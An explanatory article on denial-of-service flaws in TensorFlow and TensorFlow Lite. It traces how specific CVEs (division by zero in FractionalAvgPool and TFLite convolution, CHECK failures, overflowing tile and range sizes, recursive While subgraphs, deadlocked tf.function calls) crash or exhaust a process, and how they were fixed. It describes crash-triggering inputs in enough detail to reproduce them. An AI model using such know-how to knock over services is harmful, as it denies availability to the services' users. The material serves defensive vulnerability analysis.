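# Denial-of-service and resource-exhaustion flaws in machine-learning frameworks, and the CVE record of TensorFlow's divisions by zero

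## What a framework runs, and who can send it a bad value

A machine-learning framework is a software library for building, training and running models. The two best known are TensorFlow, which Google released in 2015, and PyTorch, which began at Facebook. A developer normally writes a short program in Python, and the framework does the arithmetic in compiled code, mostly C++, because Python alone would be too slow. The arithmetic operates on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A tensor's shape is the list of its dimensions, so a colour photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high might be stored as a tensor of shape [480, 640, 3]. A tensor with a dimension of zero is empty but still valid.

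A program can crash, hang or run out of memory when its compiled code divides by a dimension that is zero, or reserves memory for a tensor far larger than the machine can hold. If someone can make this happen on purpose, the result is a *denial of service (DoS)*, which the glossary of the US standards institute NIST defines as preventing authorized access to resources or delaying time-critical operations. TensorFlow's developers have published 433 advisories (a project's own notices of vulnerabilities), and divisions by zero recur among them.

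There is a lot of code where such a mistake can occur. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) counted more than 887,000 lines in TensorFlow 1.2.1, which also drew on 97 Python modules. The paper describes a typical application as three layers: the developer's own logic and model at the top, the framework in the middle, and the libraries that decode images, sound and file formats at the bottom. Developers often never see the code in the lower two layers.

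### From a Python call to the kernel

In TensorFlow, an operation is one step that a model can perform, such as a convolution. The compiled code that carries it out is called a kernel, and one operation may have several kernels, such as one for CPUs and one for GPUs. TensorFlow's official guide to adding operations, *Create an op*, uses a toy operation named ZeroOut, which copies a tensor of integers and sets every element except the first to zero. In Python, `zero_out([[1, 2], [3, 4]])` returns `[[1, 0], [0, 0]]`.

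Three pieces of code handle a call to ZeroOut. The first is the Python function `zero_out`, a thin wrapper that TensorFlow generates from the operation's registration, which is a C++ declaration of the operation's name and its input and output types. The second is the shape function, also named in the registration, which computes the output's shape from the input's shape without using the input's values. For ZeroOut the two shapes are the same. The third is the kernel, whose `Compute` method fetches the input, allocates an output tensor and loops over the elements.

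TensorFlow can check for a bad shape in the shape function or in the kernel. To make ZeroOut accept only one-dimensional tensors, a developer adds one call, `WithRank`, to its shape function. But shape functions run while TensorFlow is assembling the graph, the network of operations that makes up a model. Some shapes may still be unknown then, and `WithRank` lets an unknown shape through. The gap is bigger in "eager" mode, the default since version 2, in which TensorFlow executes each operation as soon as Python reaches it. According to TensorFlow's security policy, this mode skips the shape functions and every check inside them.

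That leaves the kernel, which has only the checks a programmer wrote. In the guide's example, ZeroOut, a kernel of about twenty lines, gets a setting called `preserve_index`, which selects the element to keep. TensorFlow calls such a setting an attribute, and its value stays constant once the operation is in the graph, so the kernel can check at construction that the index is not negative. The input may change at every step, so `Compute` has to check each time that the index lies inside the tensor. Without that second check, an index that is too large would make the kernel read and write past the end of the tensor, which C++ does not prevent by itself. Even the simplest version of ZeroOut checks that the input is not empty before it touches the first element.

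When a kernel's author does write the check, they usually use a macro, `OP_REQUIRES`, which takes a condition and an error. If the condition is false, the kernel stops and reports the error, and Python turns it into an exception. TensorFlow's CheckNumerics operation, for example, looks for infinities and "not a number" values in a tensor. Its documentation shows a program catching such an error with `try` and `except` and continuing to run.

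The other tool, CHECK, is an assertion that ends the whole process when its condition is false. It is meant for conditions that the programmer believes impossible. An old version of TensorFlow's GPU kernel for CheckNumerics uses both tools. CHECK lines guard two flags that should only ever be 0 or 1, because any other value would, according to a comment in the code, mean corrupted GPU memory. A few lines further down, the same code returns an ordinary error if the user's data contains an infinity.

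This division of labour works as long as outsiders cannot bring about the "impossible" condition. They could in TensorFlow's Bincount operations, which count how often each value occurs. According to Checkmarx's *Improper Check for Unusual or Exceptional Conditions*, the shape function missed some bad arguments and the kernel missed others, and a CHECK then failed when TensorFlow allocated the output. A check must also stop the kernel when it finds a bad input. Loper (2020), in *Bug fixes for tf.sparse.cross (avoid crashes on bad inputs)*, repaired an operation whose checks were in helper functions. The macro recorded the error but returned only from the helper, so the kernel kept running until it hit a fatal error.

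### Why a compiled fault takes the whole process with it

When a Python program divides an integer by zero, the interpreter checks the divisor first and raises a `ZeroDivisionError`, which the program can catch like any other exception. Compiled code divides without this check. On the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, an integer division by zero interrupts the program, and the operating system sends the process a signal, SIGFPE, which ends it by default. Dividing a floating-point number by zero normally gives infinity, but dimensions and counts are integers. An invalid memory access leads to the signal SIGSEGV, and a failed CHECK leads to SIGABRT. None of these failures raises a Python exception, so a `try` around the call cannot catch them.

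According to Python's *signal* documentation, it makes little sense for the program to install a Python handler for the signal. When the fault occurs, a low-level handler only sets a flag that makes the interpreter run the Python handler later. It then returns to the C code, which is likely to repeat the division and trigger the same signal again, so the program appears to hang instead of crashing. The Python developer vstinner (2008) wrote in a bug report that Python guards its own integers against division by zero but cannot catch the error in external modules written in C. Python signal handlers are also a poor way to enforce a time limit on hangs, because a long calculation in C may continue regardless of signals, and the limit then takes effect only after the calculation has finished.

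How much this matters depends on what else is running in the process. On a laptop, that may be one experiment. A model server may run several models in one process and answer many people at once, all of whom lose service together. Operators can have a monitor restart the server automatically, which limits the damage to a short outage and some lost requests, at least until the attacker sends the same input again.

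### Models are programs

TensorFlow's standard model format, SavedModel, stores a graph of operations along with the model's parameters, so whoever wrote the file chose which operations run. TensorFlow's developers advise users to assume that a process that loads an untrusted graph is in effect executing arbitrary code.

A model can stop the process even when the framework has no flaw. TensorFlow documents a standard operation, *tf.raw_ops.Abort*, whose only purpose is to do this. It takes an optional message and, by default, exits with an abort signal.

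Files that hold only the numbers, usually called checkpoints or weights, are safer but not harmless. PyTorch's *Security Policy* likewise describes models as programs, and recommends distributing the weights separately from the Python code, preferably in the restricted safetensors format. It says that PyTorch's own loader is also secure, as far as the developers know, if the user switches on its `weights_only` option. However, GitHub's January 2026 advisory *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* reports that a crafted weights file can corrupt memory during a `weights_only` load.

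On phones and small devices, TensorFlow models usually run in TensorFlow Lite, a separate, smaller runtime with its own kernels. Google now calls it LiteRT, but the older advisories use the old name. A developer converts a finished model to the compact `.tflite` format, as Google's *LiteRT converter for TensorFlow models* page describes, and the app loads that file on the device. Because the kernels are separate, an operation may be flawed in TensorFlow but not in TensorFlow Lite, or the reverse.

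### Three people who might supply the zero

Who can send the bad value matters a great deal, and vulnerability descriptions tend to obscure this with the word "attacker".

The first person who can send a bad value is the program author, such as a student who writes and runs Python on a university's shared notebook server. The student can call any operation with any arguments, including those that cause a crash. But the student can also use ordinary Python to end the process in one line, loop forever, fill the memory, or read any file the account can reach. A division by zero in one of the framework's kernels adds nothing to that, unless the service lets people call the framework while forbidding them everything else.

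A model supplier only provides a file, for example by uploading an image classifier to a public collection, from which a developer downloads it into an app. Such a file could exploit the flaw described in Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-29586 log*. Pooling summarises an image window by window, moving the window by a step called the stride, and TensorFlow Lite divided by the stride in the model file without checking that it was not zero. In GitHub's *`CHECK`-failures in Tensorflow* (2022), the attacker edits a SavedModel on disk so that an operation's attribute definitions appear twice, which makes an assertion fail. But a supplier whose file someone loads into full TensorFlow could instead have used the Abort operation, or done much worse. Any model can also demand more computation than the machine can provide.

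The input sender has neither code nor model to offer, only data for somebody else's model: a photo for an app that identifies plants, for instance. Here a bug can really change what the attacker is able to do. Xiao and colleagues demonstrated this with a sample TensorFlow application that classifies city sounds. A padding function in numpy, the numerical library underneath, contained a loop that never ended when it received an empty vector, and a specially made sound file was enough to hang the application. (They treat malformed training data as a separate route. Someone who contributes training data also controls nothing but data, so the same label fits.)

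Even without a bug, an input sender can flood a service with requests or send the largest ones it accepts. That takes sustained effort, and operators have standard defences such as rate limits. A bug can let the sender stop the process with one small file. But an input sender controls little of what reaches the framework. The model's author has already set the attributes, including strides, and many applications resize every photo to one standard shape before a kernel receives it. A kernel that crashes on a stride of zero may therefore be safe from anyone who can only upload pictures.

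### How flaws enter the record

Resource exhaustion is denial of service by using up memory, processor time, stack or threads. The non-profit MITRE lists the underlying weakness as *Uncontrolled Resource Consumption*, a failure to control how a product allocates and maintains a limited resource. Fuzzing means running software on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes or other errors. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and build on them, but Xiao and colleagues found that this helps little with models. In a digit classifier, for example, nearly every image takes the same path through the code, so the fuzzer gets little guidance towards a bug such as a division by zero.

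A CVE record is a public entry that gives one reported vulnerability a number and a description. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign the numbers. GitHub assigned the number for the CVE Program's *Division by 0 in `FractionalAvgPool`* (2021), which records a flaw in one of TensorFlow's pooling operations. That record also carries the label CWE-369, from a catalogue of weakness types called CWE. MITRE defines CWE-369 as dividing a value by zero. CHECK failures usually belong under CWE-617, which covers assertions that an attacker can trigger.

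CVSS scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on the assumed attack route and impact. OSV's *CVE-2021-29550* (2021) entry gives the FractionalAvgPool flaw a medium score of 5.5, assuming that the attacker already has local access and low privileges. The Bincount flaw also causes a crash when an operation receives bad arguments, but Checkmarx lists the attack as coming over a network. Neither description specifies who the attacker would be.

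The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that allows the violation of a security policy. Under these rules, brute-force flooding should not count, although a missing defence against it may. A crash harms availability, but if only people who could already stop the process can cause it, it is hard to see what they have exploited. Which of these crashes, if any, are vulnerabilities?

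The flaws may have been found through a deliberate search, or because somebody's program happened to crash on an odd input. CVE records have a field for how a flaw was discovered, but in the record for FractionalAvgPool, GitHub entered "UNKNOWN".

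## Evidence from the source code: how a zero or a wrong shape crashes the process

CVE-2021-29550, the division by zero in TensorFlow's FractionalAvgPool, arises from about ten lines of C++, none of which looks wrong on its own. FractionalAvgPool shrinks images by pooling. Ordinary pooling replaces each fixed-size block of pixels with one number. The blocks are often 2 × 2, which halves the image's height and width.

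Fractional pooling can also shrink an image by a factor that is not a whole number. According to TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.FractionalMaxPool* page, it chooses the block sizes at random while keeping them fairly uniform. For an image seven rows high and a factor of 1.44, the kernel rounds 7 / 1.44 = 4.86 down to 4 output rows, and it might then group the input rows as 2, 2, 1 and 2. FractionalMaxPool keeps the largest value in each block, and FractionalAvgPool takes the average. The caller supplies the factors in the `pooling_ratio` attribute, which has one number each for the batch size (the number of images), height, width and channels.

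### One row divided by slightly more than one

The advisory behind the CVE Program's record includes a short Python program that crashes TensorFlow. It passes in a single image of a single pixel, as a tensor of shape [1, 1, 1, 1] that holds the number 60. All the ratios are 1.0 except the one for the height, which is 1.0000014345305555. To get the height of the output, the kernel divides the height of the input by this ratio and rounds down:

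floor(1 / 1.0000014345305555) = floor(0.9999986) = 0

This division is safe because the ratio is not zero, but the output now has a height of 0. The kernel passes both heights, 1 and 0, to a helper function named `GeneratePoolingSequence`, which sets where each block begins and ends. The helper first checks whether the input rows divide evenly among the output rows, in which case every block can have the same height. It does this by computing `input_length % output_length`, the remainder of an integer division, and comparing it with 0. Here that means dividing 1 by 0, which ends the process on an x86 processor.

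Any ratio larger than the dimension gives an output size of zero, so the crash doesn't depend on the particular sixteen-decimal number used in the program. That number was also within the permitted range, since TensorFlow's documentation specifies ratios of at least 1.0. The documentation gives [1.0, 1.44, 1.73, 1.0] as an example of a valid list. A later advisory in the GitHub Advisory Database uses the same list, with an image one row high, to crash the related operation FractionalMaxPool, so ratios that follow the documentation can still crash the process.

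FractionalMaxPool computed its output size with the same formula as FractionalAvgPool and called the same helper. TensorFlow's developers fixed FractionalAvgPool in version 2.5.0 but FractionalMaxPool only in 2.8.0, and they backported both fixes to some older versions. According to a comment in the FractionalMaxPool code, the formula must match the one in the shape function, so the same rounding existed in at least three places.

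### The check that released builds left out

The old FractionalAvgPool kernel (TensorFlow, 2016) validated several arguments but never compared a ratio with the size of the dimension it applied to. It used `OP_REQUIRES`, the macro that returns an error, to check that the list of ratios had four entries, that the random seeds were consistent and that the input had four dimensions. It also checked that the first or the last ratio was 1, although the documentation requires both to be 1.

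Directly after the code that computes each output size, the kernel had `DCHECK_GT(output_size[i], 0)`, an assertion that the size is greater than zero. DCHECK is the debug version of CHECK. Developers can compile the same source code as a debug build, which helps them look for mistakes, or as a release build, which runs faster and is what users normally install. According to the CVE Program's record, the DCHECK line does nothing in a release build.

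Such a macro saves time, because a kernel may run millions of times and some assertions are slow. In the kernel that computes gradients for FractionalMaxPool, for example, a DCHECK inside two nested loops compares every element of one tensor with the matching element of another. By contrast, a permanent check comparing four output sizes with zero would have taken almost no time.

The process would also have crashed in a debug build, because a failed DCHECK aborts it just as a failed CHECK does. The developer would have seen an abort with a line number instead of an arithmetic fault. Whoever wrote the line had considered a zero and concluded that it could not happen, mistakenly treating something the caller controls as an internal fact.

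Vulnerability descriptions sometimes confuse CHECK and DCHECK. OSV's *TensorFlow vulnerable to `CHECK`-fail in `tensorflow::full_type::SubstituteFromAttrs`* (2022) reports a CHECK failure when a type definition does not have exactly three arguments, but the line it quotes is a DCHECK. Release builds omit that line, so the code tries to fetch three arguments whether or not they exist. The process may still stop there, but for a different reason than the title suggests.

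### Why integers trap and floating-point numbers do not

All 4,294,967,296 bit patterns of a 32-bit integer represent ordinary numbers, so none is left to mean "no answer". Floating-point formats, which represent fractions and very large numbers, reserve some patterns for infinity and for NaN ("not a number"). Dividing 5.0 by 0.0 therefore gives infinity, dividing 0.0 by 0.0 gives NaN, and the program keeps running.

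The processor also sets a flag that a program can check afterwards. Szabolcs Nagy (2022), an Arm engineer, explained on a mailing list that floating-point division by zero sets this flag, but integer operations must not change it. Processors can often interrupt the program on a floating-point division by zero too, but this is normally off. Fabian Vogt, a developer at the Linux company SUSE, found that Arm's specification makes this a setting that appears to be off by default.

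When a program divides an integer by zero, an x86 processor interrupts it, which is called a trap. The FPE in the resulting signal, SIGFPE, stands for "floating-point exception", but floating-point division by zero does not normally cause it.

Near the end of the FractionalAvgPool kernel, one line divides the sum of each block by the number of elements in it. TensorFlow compiles the kernel for two integer types and two floating-point types, and the count has the same type as the data. If a block contained no elements, the floating-point versions would produce NaN, while the integer versions would normally trap on an x86 machine and crash the process. Only a DCHECK guards this line too. A NaN is less disruptive than a crash but harder to notice, because it can pass through the rest of the model and spoil the prediction without an error message.

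### What an Arm processor does instead

Arm processors, which nearly all phones use, handle integer division by zero differently and do not trap. Arm's *SDIV (quotient)* (2026), the reference page for the 64-bit signed division instruction, specifies that dividing by zero writes zero to the result register. The 32-bit reference by Arm (2026) gives the same rule in pseudocode.

Software developers have run into this difference repeatedly. A maintainer of the compiler GCC (2013) confirmed that one of its tests failed on 64-bit Arm because the processor does not trap on integer division, and added that trapping would need a new compiler option. *AArch64 : divbyzero test fails*, a bug report for the programming language Haskell, describes a program that divides 5 by 0 on 64-bit Arm Linux, prints "0" and exits without an error. coderapp's *Division by zero not causing runtime exception on Nvidia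 Jetson* reposts a similar question about a small computer often used for machine learning.

| Calculation | x86 processor | Arm processor in a phone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 0, integers | trap | 0 |
| 5 % 0, integers | trap | 5 |
| −2,147,483,648 / −1, 32-bit integers | trap | −2,147,483,648 |
| 5.0 / 0.0, floating point | infinity | infinity |
| 0.0 / 0.0, floating point | NaN | NaN |

The remainder on Arm is 5 because of how compilers calculate it. *Divide and Conquer* (Shore, 2014), an article on Arm's site, calls the remainder operator a "divide in disguise". The program divides, multiplies the quotient by the divisor and subtracts the product from the original number, so 5 % 0 becomes 5 − 0 × 0. The third row of the table is an overflow because the correct answer, 2,147,483,648, is one too large for a signed 32-bit integer. Arm keeps the lowest 32 bits and gives no indication that the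 result is wrong.

TensorFlow Lite has its own series of CVE records for division by zero. On most phones, these flaws should not crash the app in the way the records describe. Instead, the kernel continues with a 0 in place of a real quotient and may use it as a size or a position in memory. Depending on the code that follows, the result could be an empty output, a wrong answer or a different crash.

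Small devices also vary in how they handle division by zero. Shore explains that Arm's A cores, the kind in phones, always return zero, whereas R cores (for real-time systems) and M cores (for microcontrollers) can be set to raise an exception. Some older cores lack a division instruction, so programs on them call a library routine instead. TensorFlow Lite also runs on ordinary PCs, where the x86 behaviour applies.

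The compiler adds another uncertainty, because the C and C++ standards leave integer division by zero undefined. Richard Biener, a GCC developer, pointed out that GCC generally takes advantage of this, which makes it difficult to get an exception reliably. For instance, a compiler may assume that a divisor is never zero and delete a later test for zero. GCC can insert an explicit test before each division if a developer asks for it, but without one, a program cannot count on division by zero either trapping or returning zero.

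The same applies to the full version of TensorFlow on an Arm server. In the FractionalAvgPool example, 1 % 0 would be 1, so the comparison with 0 would be false. The helper would then try to plan blocks for an output with no rows, and the outcome would depend on the rest of the function. The CVE record describes a runtime crash but doesn't mention the processor.

### An empty batch in TensorFlow Lite's convolution code

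A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. It is the basic step of many image models, so a flaw here affects far more models than one in fractional pooling. Corgea's *Division by zero in TFLite's convolution code* carries the advisory for CVE-2021-29594, which covers several divisions whose divisor the user controls and the code does not check. The advisory gives one example:

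`const int input_size = NumElements(input) / SizeOfDimension(input, 0);`

The line calculates how many numbers belong to each image in a batch. Eight colour images of 64 × 64 pixels contain 98,304 numbers in total. Dimension 0 is the batch, so the kernel divides by 8 and gets 12,288 numbers per image. An empty batch has no elements and a batch dimension of 0, so the kernel computes 0 / 0.

Neither function on that line protects against this. In TensorFlow's helper file, `SizeOfDimension` returns the number stored in the tensor's shape without checking it. That number can come from the model file or from an application that resizes the model's input before running the model.

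In the old source code (TensorFlow, 2017), this division appears only in two "hybrid" convolution functions, which handle models that combine floating-point inputs with 8-bit weights. Developers store weights in 8 bits to make models smaller. The hybrid functions also convert each image to 8 bits before multiplying, so they have to find where one image ends and the next begins. A model with ordinary floating-point weights never executes the division.

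On an x86 machine, an empty batch in a hybrid convolution crashes the process. On an Arm phone, the division by zero should give 0, and the loop that follows would not run because it runs once per image. The function would then call the actual convolution with an empty batch. This much follows from the code, but finding out whether the remaining steps handle an empty tensor or fail somewhere else would require a test on a phone.

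Before running a model, TensorFlow Lite calls `Prepare`, which checks the tensors and works out how much memory each step needs. For hybrid models, `Prepare` divides the number of elements by the number of channels in the filter. It checks that the input and the filter have the same number of channels, but this check also passes when both have zero. Because both values come from the same model file, the check offers little protection against a file that sets both to zero.

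`Prepare` also passes the model's strides to `ComputePaddingHeightWidth` without checking them. TensorFlow Lite's pooling code divided by a stride of zero in this same function, as Arch Linux recorded for CVE-2021-29586. Pooling and convolution share the function, and in each case the caller was responsible for ruling out a stride of zero. On Arm, a stride of zero would presumably produce an output with no height or width.

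Empty batches could also cause a division by zero in the full version of TensorFlow. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-29573 log* describes the flaw in MaxPoolGradWithArgmax, an operation models use during training. Its kernel divided by the batch dimension without first checking for zero.

### Other ways for a bad shape to crash the process

Some kernels crash because of a deliberate check in the code. During training, the kernel for FractionalMaxPoolGrad finds which pixel supplied the largest value in each block. It first fills a list with −1, meaning "no pixel yet", and then works through the blocks, whose boundaries the caller supplies in separate tensors. If the boundaries leave out part of the output, some entries remain −1. TensorFlow (2016) guarded the next step with a CHECK, which ends the process if an entry, such as −1, does not point inside the tensor. This flaw is CVE-2022-35981.

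The CHECK is a crude way to handle bad arguments, but without it the kernel would add a number at position −1, in memory just before the start of the tensor. An immediate abort is safer. A CHECK failure by itself cannot cause anything worse than a crash, because the process does not execute another instruction of the kernel.

A null pointer usually has a similar effect. A pointer holds a memory address, and a null pointer holds address zero, which by convention means that it points to nothing. TensorFlow Lite models refer to tensors by number, and helper functions turn each number into a pointer. One version of the helper file contains a basic function, with a comment that it assumes a valid number, and code that validates the number first. The old convolution code gets a pointer to its input tensor and reads the tensor's shape through it without checking whether it is null. If the pointer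 were null, the processor would try to read an address close to zero. Operating systems normally block access to that region, so the process would receive SIGSEGV and end.

An integer overflow often causes no crash at the point where it happens. To count the elements of a tensor, TensorFlow Lite multiplies its dimensions, and TensorFlow's older helper did so without checking whether the product still fits into 64 bits. Suppose a model file contains a tensor with four dimensions of 65,536 each. The true product is 2 to the power of 64, one more than the largest number that 64 bits can represent, and the count normally wraps around to 0. A tensor too large for any computer now looks empty. If the program reserves memory according to this count and later loops over the individual dimensions, it runs far beyond the space it reserved. A newer version of the helper has a guard in the multiplication,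 but only in debug builds, so it has the same weakness as the DCHECK in FractionalAvgPool. (A large size that does not overflow can still use up all the memory, which is a separate problem.)

The most dangerous of these faults is out-of-bounds access, in which the code reads or writes memory outside the tensor. The fractional pooling operations had this flaw too. According to GitHub's *FractionalMaxPool and FractionalAVGPool heap out-of-bounds acess* (2022), a ratio smaller than 1 triggers it in both. A ratio of 0.5 specifies an output with twice as many rows as the input, although these operations are supposed to shrink images. The check developers had added against division by zero did not catch this, because 0.5 is smaller than any nonzero dimension.

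Such an access may hit a forbidden address and crash the process. If it succeeds, a read can reveal other data in the process's memory, and a write can change it. An attacker who can choose what to overwrite, and with what, may be able to make the process run their own instructions. *CVE-2022-41900 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that the pooling flaw can lead to "a crash or remote code execution". Its description does not explain how an attacker would get from the bad ratio to running code, which can be difficult, so remote code execution is better treated as a possibility than as a demonstrated attack.

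An integer overflow can become just as serious if the program uses the wrong result to decide how much memory to reserve. A division by zero on x86 does not carry that risk, because the process ends at the division. The risk on Arm is less clear because execution continues with a quotient of 0, and each kernel has to be checked to see whether that 0 leads to a bad memory access.

### A check that returns an error

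The usual fix is short. For example, in the current version of TensorFlow's *fractional_avg_pool_op.cc* (2016), the kernel uses `OP_REQUIRES` to check that `input_size[i] >= pooling_ratio_[i]` before it computes the output size. If the check fails, the kernel returns an error giving the dimension, its size and the ratio, and the process keeps running.

A second check, which runs when TensorFlow constructs the kernel, rejects any ratio below 1. With both checks in place, the ratio is at least 1 and the dimension is at least as large as the ratio, so dividing the dimension by the ratio and rounding down gives an output size of at least 1 and at most the input size. The old DCHECK is still in the code, and its assumption now holds.

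The check needs to be in a function that can report an error. `GeneratePoolingSequence`, where the fatal division happens, returns a list of numbers and has no way to report one. The developers therefore put the test in `Compute`, the kernel's main function, before it calls the helper. TensorFlow Lite has a similar macro, `TF_LITE_ENSURE`, which makes the current function return an error status. But the old hybrid convolution functions returned nothing, so adding a test inside them would also have meant changing their return type and the code that called them.

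Developers fix CHECK failures by replacing the assertion with a test of the same condition. According to Miggo, a security company, the fix for FractionalMaxPoolGrad replaced two assertions, the CHECK on the pixel's position and the DCHECK inside the nested loops, with `OP_REQUIRES` checks that produce an error message on failure. TensorFlow's *fractional_max_pool_op.cc* (2016) now runs the nested-loop check in release builds too, comparing every element, so the kernel does a little more work on each call.

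Repairs of this kind depend on someone thinking of every bad combination. The gradient kernel for FractionalAvgPool originally checked little more than whether the input list giving the original image's shape had four entries. The repaired version also rejects empty tensors, lists of block boundaries that are too short, and negative positions. Its new check for integer overflow seems to use the wrong number, because it multiplies the dimensions of the list, which always has length 4, instead of the four values stored in it. Later lines reject a zero among those values, but none tests whether their product is too large.

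## Evidence from code and measurement: inputs that use up memory, time or stack

The kernels described so far crash because a zero or a wrong shape reaches code that cannot handle it. A kernel can also bring down a service while calculating correctly. TensorFlow's tile operation repeats a tensor, so tiling [1, 2] three times gives [1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2]. The size of the output is the size of the input multiplied by the repeat count for each dimension, so repeat counts only a few digits long can specify an output that needs more memory than any computer has.

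### A small number that sets a large allocation

OSV's *Overflow/crash in `tf.tile` when tiling tensor is large* (2021) contains a program that repeats a one-element tensor, of shape [1, 1, 1], 100,000,000 times along each dimension. The output would have 10²⁴ elements, but the largest signed 64-bit integer is about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. A CHECK detected the overflow and aborted the process.

Much smaller repeat counts can exhaust a machine without any overflow. Each number in this program takes up 8 bytes:

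| Repeats along each dimension | Elements in the output | Memory needed | Likely result before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 8 GB | fits on a large server, may exhaust a laptop |
| 10,000 | 10¹² | 8 TB | allocation fails on nearly every machine |
| 100,000,000 | 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ bytes | CHECK failure |

A check for overflow rejects only the last row. The other two describe valid tensors, and whether they fit depends on the machine.

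The range operation, which lists the numbers from a start to a limit, has the same property. Its output has (limit − start) / step elements, so a start of −10³⁸ and a limit of 1 specify about 10³⁸ of them. OSV lists this call as a crash, along with one that creates a sparse matrix with 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 rows. That is the largest signed 64-bit integer, but the old code mixed 64-bit integers with floating-point numbers, which have only 53 significant bits. The nearest floating-point value is one higher, which is too large for a signed 64-bit integer. TensorFlow's developers fixed these crashes in version 2.7.0 and fixed more overflows in the range operation in 2.8.0. The overflows fixed in 2.8.0 could cause "extremely large allocations", according to OSV's *Integer overflow in Tensorflow*.

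In the StringNGrams operation, a negative number led to an enormous allocation. N-grams are runs of neighbouring words, such as "the cat" and "cat sat" in "the cat sat". The kernel calculates the length of each joined string and reserves memory for it. The program in GCVE's *Bad alloc in `StringNGrams` caused by integer conversion* (2021) specifies n-grams of −80 and −60 words, which can make the calculated length negative. The function that reserves the memory takes an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative, so C++ silently converts the length. On a 64-bit Linux machine, −1 becomes 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 bytes, or about 18 million terabytes.

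### When a clean out-of-memory error is enough

When an allocation fails, TensorFlow can return an error that Python turns into an exception, as it does for a bad shape. This seems like correct behaviour. If someone tiles a tensor to 8 TB on a machine with 64 GB of memory, the machine cannot produce the result, and an error lets the process continue with other work. By this standard, tile was flawed at 100,000,000 repeats but not at 10,000.

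An operation can raise an error and still crash the process, so a test that checks only for the error message can miss the crash. In RaggedRange, which produces several ranges at once, a limit of 10²⁰ overflowed when the kernel converted it to a 64-bit integer. According to OSV, this triggered the appropriate error, InvalidArgument, but also an abort signal that crashed the program.

An out-of-memory error can also be misleading when the real fault is an invalid argument. GCVE's *Memory exhaustion in Tensorflow* (2022) describes a second StringNGrams flaw, in which a padding width of −5, applied to a single six-character string, caused an integer overflow and then used up the memory. A padding width of −5 makes no sense, so the kernel should have rejected it before reserving any memory. Even a clean out-of-memory error would have led users to think that a machine with more memory could run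 the operation. The developers had fixed the negative n-gram widths in version 2.6.0 but did not check the padding width until 2.8.0.

Linux may not report an error, because it normally lets programs reserve more memory than is available, since many never use all of it. An 8 GB allocation may therefore succeed on a machine with 6 GB free, and the shortage appears only as tile fills in the output. Linux then kills a process, often the one using the most memory, but it can be a different program. The 8 TB allocation fails immediately, so a request that large may do less harm than one that almost fits.

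A kernel that stops early and returns an error because of a bad input may skip the line that releases memory it has already reserved. This is called a memory leak. TensorFlow's advisories include one leak in decoding PNG images (TFSA-2022-048) and another when a graph contains an invalid node (TFSA-2022-041). An input sender might be able to exploit a leak in image decoding by uploading one picture after another. If each upload leaked 1 MB, about 8,000 uploads would use up 8 GB of spare memory.

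The rule should therefore apply only when the arguments are valid and the process survives and releases what it reserved. It also does not help with inputs that use up time, because a kernel can return an error when an allocation fails, but an endless loop never reaches a point where it could return one.

### Computations that never finish

The operations in a TensorFlow Lite model must not be connected in a loop, but old versions of the runtime did not check for this. CIRCL's *Stack overflow due to looping TFLite subgraph* (2021) records the flaw as CVE-2021-29591. A model supplier could include a loop, and an app that ran the model would never get a result.

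Some model files could crash the app by using up its stack, the region of memory where a thread keeps track of its function calls. TensorFlow Lite has a While operation that repeats part of a model, called the body, for as long as a condition holds. The condition and the body are each a small graph, or subgraph. If a model file made the loop and its body the same subgraph, the function that evaluates the loop, `Eval`, would call itself again before the first call had finished, and so on. Each unfinished call takes up space on the stack. The main thread of a Linux program normally has 8 MB of stack, so if each call used 1 KB, about 8,000 nested calls would fill it in a fraction of a second.

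GitHub labelled the flaw as an infinite loop, and NVD added a second label for uncontrolled recursion. The distinction matters to whoever runs the model because a monitor can restart a crashed process, but a looping process is still running and may just look busy. Both organisations also scored the flaw as a serious threat to confidential data, although its description mentions only the hang and the crash.

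TensorFlow's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.5.0, but rejecting circular connections does not guarantee that a model finishes. A supplier can still write a valid While operation whose condition is always true. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide for every program whether it will stop, so a checker cannot catch all such models in advance. An app that runs strangers' models needs a time limit, preferably one that a separate process enforces.

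A program can also hang without computing anything. TensorFlow developers can mark a Python function with `tf.function` to turn it into a graph. NVD's *CVE-2021-41213 Detail* describes how two such functions that call each other can deadlock, which means the program waits for something that can never happen. TensorFlow's advisory for this flaw is TFSA-2021-180.

Corgea's *Deadlock in mutually recursive `tf.function` objects* gives an example of two functions that call each other, subtracting 1 from a number each time. In ordinary Python, `fun1(9)` calls `fun2(8)`, which calls `fun1(7)`, and so on until the chain ends at `fun1(1)`. TensorFlow uses a lock when converting a function to a graph, so that two threads cannot convert the same function at once. The lock was non-reentrant, meaning that the thread holding it could not take it again. When the chain returned to `fun1`, the thread had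 to wait for a lock it already held. A process stuck this way uses almost no processor time, so it would not set off an alarm for high load.

According to NVD, the attack "is not a frequent scenario". A victim has to load a model with such functions and then call one of them, and a supplier who can get a victim to do that could already use the Abort operation to end the process.

The most troubling of these hangs is CVE-2017-12852, the endless loop in NumPy's padding function, because someone who supplied the input could trigger it. Xiao and colleagues used it to hang a sound classifier and traced the problem to the loop's condition. The loop continued while the remaining padding exceeded a "safe" amount that depended on the vector's length. For an empty vector, this amount was negative, so the condition stayed true. Because NumPy's padding code was written in Python, a time limit in the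 same program could at least have interrupted the loop, which it could not do for a long calculation in C++.

### Sponge examples: valid inputs with unusual costs

An attacker may not need a bug if some inputs take far more work to process than others. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for such inputs in *Sponge Examples* and named them for their ability to soak up energy. They compared inputs of the same length, so input size could not be the cause of the extra work.

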